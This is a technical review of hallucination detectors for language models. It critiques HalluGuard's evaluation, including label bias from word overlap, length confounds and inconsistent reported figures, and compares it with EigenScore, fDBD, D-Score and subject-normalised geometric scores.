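| Model | HalluGuard, overlap | EigenScore, overlap | HalluGuard, judge | EigenScore, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.755 | 0.734 | 0.624 | 0.620 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.801 | 0.795 | 0.710 | 0.661 |
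| Mistral-7B | 0.823 | 0.753 | 0.649 | 0.646 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.846 | 0.777 | 0.718 | 0.661 |

Both detectors' AUROCs fall by 0.09 to 0.17 when a language model judges the answers. HalluGuard's lead almost disappears with Mistral-7B, shrinks slightly with QwQ-32B, and grows with OPT-6.7B.

Word overlap makes mistakes in both directions. Suppose the question is who founded the Ford Motor Company, and the reference answer is "Henry Ford":

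| Answer | Overlap score | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Henry Ford | 1 | Correct |
| Edsel Ford | 0.5 | Correct |
| The company was founded in Detroit by the American industrialist Henry Ford | 0.29 | Hallucination |

With a two-word reference, any answer of twelve or more words counts as a hallucination, even if it contains the right name.

Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress*, measured how often this matters. They selected 200 answers from a Mistral model, deliberately including many on which the two rules disagreed, and three people checked them. Both rules caught 96% of the wrong answers, but only 40% of the answers flagged by the overlap rule were wrong, compared with 74% for the language-model judge. This selection exaggerates the problem. On the full datasets, 63% of the Mistral answers and 73% of the Llama answers flagged by the overlap rule were also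 wrong according to the judge.

The choice of rule can change which detector looks best. Janiak and colleagues tested detectors on three question-answering datasets and averaged the AUROCs:

| Detector | Llama 3.1, overlap | Llama 3.1, judge | Mistral, overlap | Mistral, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EigenScore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
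| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |

EigenScore scores higher than semantic entropy on both models under the overlap rule, but lower under the judge. The largest drop the researchers report is 45.9%, for perplexity with Mistral on one dataset, where the AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.584. They divide the drop by the lower figure; relative to the original AUROC, it is 31%.

### Answer length

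The overlap rule penalises long answers, so its labelling errors favour any detector whose score rises with length, whereas random errors would pull every detector's AUROC towards 0.5. Janiak and colleagues found that EigenScore's correlation with answer length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral. When they duplicated sentences in Mistral's answers, which adds no information, the AUROC under overlap labels rose from 0.852 to 0.964 on one dataset.

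Length is also a clue to correctness, since wrong answers tended to be longer even by the judge's labels. With those labels and five example answers in the prompt, the average length of the sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.721 for Llama and 0.713 for Mistral, compared with 0.747 and 0.694 for EigenScore. The examples also led the models to use a short answer format, which reduced the gap between the two labelling rules, from 0.077 to 0.014 for EigenScore with Llama.

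HalluGuard's determinant term is closely related to EigenScore, so length may explain part of its performance too. Zeng and colleagues do not compare the score with a length baseline or report its correlation with length.

The HalluGuard paper also uses labels based on word overlap for PAWS, a set of sentence pairs that share most of their words but can differ in meaning. With QwQ-32B, HalluGuard reached an AUROC of 0.912 on PAWS, compared with 0.864 for the best competing method, and the paper concludes that HalluGuard captures subtle errors of meaning. Word overlap is a poor way to label such errors, because the paired sentences overlap heavily whether or not they mean the same thing.

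Automatic labels remain common. *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (2026) uses them but acknowledges their biases and reports how well the labels agree with a separately released judge.

### Disagreement among samples or internal geometry

HalluGuard normally represents each of its ten sampled answers by a hidden state of the model that wrote it. Zeng and colleagues tested the importance of this choice by using separate text-embedding models instead. These models read only the words of an answer and have no access to the internal state that produced it. The AUROCs for QwQ-32B were:

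| Source of the answer vectors | RAGTruth | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own hidden states | 0.846 | 0.758 | 0.743 |
| E5 | 0.827 | 0.731 | 0.720 |
| SimCSE | 0.821 | 0.721 | 0.712 |
| BERT | 0.814 | 0.709 | 0.704 |

HalluGuard keeps most of its advantage over chance when external embeddings replace the hidden states. On RAGTruth, it scores 0.346 above the chance level of 0.5 with hidden states and 0.314 above it with BERT, or 91% as much. Across five models and three benchmarks, BERT keeps between 79% and 91% of the advantage, and E5 keeps between 87% and 95%. Zeng and colleagues nevertheless argue that the losses show that HalluGuard captures the geometry of reasoning, which external embeddings cannot fully preserve.

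When BERT supplies the vectors, HalluGuard still scores higher on RAGTruth than EigenScore's 0.777, although EigenScore uses hidden states. This version keeps more than half of HalluGuard's lead over EigenScore. Most of the signal therefore seems to be available from the text of the ten answers, probably from how much they disagree.

Disagreement among the samples may not explain the whole result. Text embeddings also reflect length and style, and the term log σ_max may still have used the original model. Two other measures of disagreement did much worse in the same RAGTruth test, with AUROCs of 0.709 for word overlap among the samples and 0.665 for semantic entropy. The encoder comparison uses only overlap labels. A more informative test would use the judge's labels and compare HalluGuard with the average distance between the BERT vectors.

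### The terms of the score and the search experiment

The correlations that Zeng and colleagues cite for their division of hallucinations are:

| Term | SQuAD | MATH-500 | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| det(K) | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| log σ_max − log κ² | 0.39 | 0.88 | 0.67 |

SQuAD tests reading comprehension, and MATH-500 is a set of mathematics problems. On TruthfulQA, where errors often come from popular misconceptions, the two correlations are nearly equal. The main text describes these correlations as "between NTK proxies and task families", which doesn't specify the second variable. A later analysis uses detection performance as that variable. The benchmarks also differ in answer length and format, so the causes of the errors may not explain the contrast.

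Another test made reasoning on MATH-500 progressively less stable and measured how closely HalluGuard's score followed the resulting trend. The correlation was 0.985 when the score included the condition-number term and 0.890 when it didn't. This is evidence that the term helps the score track overall difficulty, but a score can do that without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones at any given level of difficulty.

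The search experiment measured whether a detector can improve answers as well as flag them. At each step of a solution, the program kept the ten partial solutions that the detector rated best. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 and Llama 3.1 8B on Natural, a collection of instruction-following tasks:

| Method | MATH-500 | Natural |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompting | 72.70 | 55.24 |
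| Search with HalluGuard | 81.00 | 70.96 |
| Search with an energy score | 78.00 | 68.59 |
| Search with perplexity | 77.10 | 67.51 |
| Search with EigenScore | 74.90 | 67.42 |

Much of the improvement comes from the search. On Natural, even the worst detector raised accuracy by more than ten points. HalluGuard's lead over the energy score on MATH-500 is 15 of the 500 problems, and Zeng and colleagues give no margin of error. The search also needs a separate score for each partial solution, but the HalluGuard procedure they describe gives a single score to a set of ten answers, and they do not explain how they adapted it.

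### Inconsistencies and replication

Some of the reported figures are inconsistent. Two appendix tables give the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, and the share of hallucinations caught when 5% and when 10% of right answers are falsely flagged. For GPT-2 on RAGTruth, all three HalluGuard figures are exactly ten percentage points higher in one table than in the other. With the lower figures, HalluGuard would score below SAPLMA, a classifier trained on hidden states, on two of the three measures. For GPT-2, Mistral-7B and QwQ-32B, the TruthfulQA figures in one table are identical to the HaluEval figures in the other. Zeng and colleagues do not explain the differences or the matches.

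Another possible but surprising result is HalluGuard's performance on GSM8K with QwQ-32B. It reportedly catches 78.9% of wrong answers while flagging 10% of right ones, yet its AUROC is only 0.758. If both figures use the same labels, then among the answers it doesn't flag, wrong answers must be scored as safer than right ones in about 75% of pairs or more. A score with no information about these answers would give 50%. The appendix also reports results for six text-only models on POPE, which tests whether models describe objects that are absent from an image, but it doesn't explain how the models received the images.

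These may be clerical errors, but they make independent tests more important. Zeng and colleagues published the paper at ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, but no one appears to have independently replicated its results yet.

### Geometric detectors without a tangent kernel

Other recent detectors use the geometry of hidden states, but their developers don't claim a link to the tangent kernel. *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Pourreza and colleagues, 2026) adapts two scores from image classification. It treats each step of text generation as a classification problem whose classes are the possible next tokens.

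One score, fDBD, measures how far the final hidden state is from a point where another token would become the most probable. For each rival token, the distance is the gap between the two logits divided by the length of the difference between the two tokens' weight vectors. With a gap of 2 and a difference of length 4, the distance is 0.5. The method divides each distance by the hidden state's distance from an estimated average state, then averages the results over likely rivals and all the tokens in the answer. Short distances indicate a likely error.

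Despite its origin, the score does not compare an answer with the training data. Its main ingredient is a logit gap, so it is closer to a measure of confidence than of unfamiliarity. The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.2 with three billion parameters on common-sense questions (CSQA) and two sets of mathematics problems:

| Detector | CSQA | GSM8K | AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|
| fDBD | 0.692 | 0.764 | 0.762 |
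| Largest token probability | 0.660 | 0.739 | 0.660 |
| Perplexity | 0.632 | 0.696 | 0.729 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.606 | 0.644 | 0.647 |

The labelling problem affects these results less, because each answer is a number or one of several options. However, the improvements are modest. On Qwen-2.5 with seven billion parameters, fDBD's lead over the best existing detector ranged from 0.01 on GSM8K to about 0.04 on the other two. The sampling methods compared only three answers per question. Liu and colleagues also note that fDBD's advantage can shrink on TriviaQA, where answers are only a few tokens long. Its practical advantage is speed, since it needs only one answer and adds about 2% to the generation time.

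In *D-Score*, Raimondi, Evangelista and colleagues (2026) instead count the main directions in the hidden states of a single text. Their score is the number of singular values of the matrix of token states that are within a chosen factor of the largest. With singular values of 10, 6, 3 and 0.5 and a factor of 4, the score is 3. They treat a high score as a warning of hallucination, on the theory that a model processing a false claim represents both the claim and the information that conflicts with it. They report that the score outperformed other detectors on two datasets and three models.

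Raimondi and colleagues limit their theory to errors that the model can recognise internally. If the model has learned a falsehood as fact, there is no conflict to detect. They also warn that a complex but accurate text may activate many directions. They interpret a wider spread in the spectrum as more risk, as in EigenScore, which conflicts with the claim that a high HalluGuard determinant means safety. The matrices differ, though, since theirs contains the tokens of one text and HalluGuard's contains ten answers.

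### Factual errors that keep the same wording

Marín (2026), in *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, argues that angles between text embeddings cannot separate a wrong answer from a right one that differs by a single word. Embedding models learn to place texts with similar words and topics close together, whether or not the texts are true. If the question asks for the capital of Australia, the directions from its embedding to the embeddings of "Sydney" and "Canberra" are therefore almost the same.

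Marín tested a score based on the direction from question to answer, using 817 pairs of true and false answers from TruthfulQA. Its AUROC was 0.535, with a 95% confidence interval that includes chance. Plain similarity between question and answer scored 0.365, so the false answers tended to be closer to the questions. A classifier trained on the embeddings reached 0.731, but Marín attributes this to style, because the true answers in TruthfulQA are longer and more hedged. The result applies to angles between embeddings and does not rule out detecting factual errors from the hidden states of the model that wrote the answer.

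Marín also found that false answers written for a benchmark can be too easy to detect. HaluEval, one of the benchmarks in HalluGuard's tests, contains false answers that ChatGPT wrote on request. In 88% to 97% of pairs, depending on the embedding model, the true answer was closer to the question than the false one. Guessing would give 50%. For answers that a non-expert wrote from memory, the figure was 69% to 78%. This set has only 212 pairs and a single writer, but its true and false answers have similar lengths.

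This also affects methods that compare several samples. If a model answers "Canberra" half the time and "Sydney" the other half, the answers contradict each other, but their vectors may be no further apart than those of two rewordings of the same answer. The determinant of the matrix of their inner products could then miss the contradiction. Semantic entropy is better suited to this case because it groups answers by meaning before measuring how much they vary.

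### Mixed subjects

A score that separates right answers from wrong ones within each subject can fail when the subjects are mixed. Suppose right answers score 1 in mathematics and 5 in history, while wrong ones score 2 and 6. The AUROC is 1 within each subject. It falls to 0.75 when the subjects are combined, because wrong mathematics answers score lower than right history answers, and no single threshold separates right from wrong in both subjects.

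Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues found this effect in the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B (*What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, 2025). They wrote correct and incorrect numerical answers to multiplication, history and word-counting questions and had the model process them. One of their scores was the log-determinant of the Gram matrix of an answer's token states, divided by the number of tokens. For the largest errors, its AUROC was 0.92 in multiplication, 0.69 in history and 0.53 in counting, but only 0.57 on all three together.

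The score's accuracy also varied widely across other kinds of fault. It detected irrelevant answers with an AUROC of 0.94. For incoherent answers, which repeated a reply several times with different numbers, the AUROC was 0.03, so the score almost always rated the contradictory text as safer. This is probably because repetition makes the token vectors more redundant, which lowers the determinant.

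To correct for differences between subjects, Yeats and colleagues compare each answer with altered versions of itself:

1. Locate the number in the answer.
2. Make six copies in which the number is higher or lower by 1, 2 or 5.
3. Compute the score for the original and for each copy.
4. Subtract the copies' mean score from the original's score, and divide by the copies' standard deviation.

If a correct answer in one subject scores 1 and its altered copies average 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the normalised score is −2. A correct history answer that scores 5, with copies averaging 6 and the same standard deviation, also gets −2, so one threshold can serve both subjects. Normalising the scores raised the AUROC from 0.56 to 0.96 on the mildest errors across all three subjects.

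The improvement is large, but the conditions were favourable. All the answers were numbers, which are easy to locate and alter. Yeats and colleagues also report the best result from any of the model's 32 layers. They suggest that another language model could locate the answer in ordinary text, but choosing suitable alterations for a name or an explanation is harder. The method also relies on the true answer standing out from its neighbours in the model's hidden states. If the model has learned a wrong date, that date may stand out instead.

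Generalising across subjects has become a separate research goal. Deng et al. (2026), in *Beyond In-Domain Detection*, report that their detector, SpikeScore, generalises better than earlier methods. Zeng and colleagues report HalluGuard's results separately for each benchmark, so it is unclear whether a single threshold would work across subjects. They suggest rescaling each term by its mean and spread on a validation set, but this would not solve the problem if the set mixes subjects, because every question would get the same adjustment.
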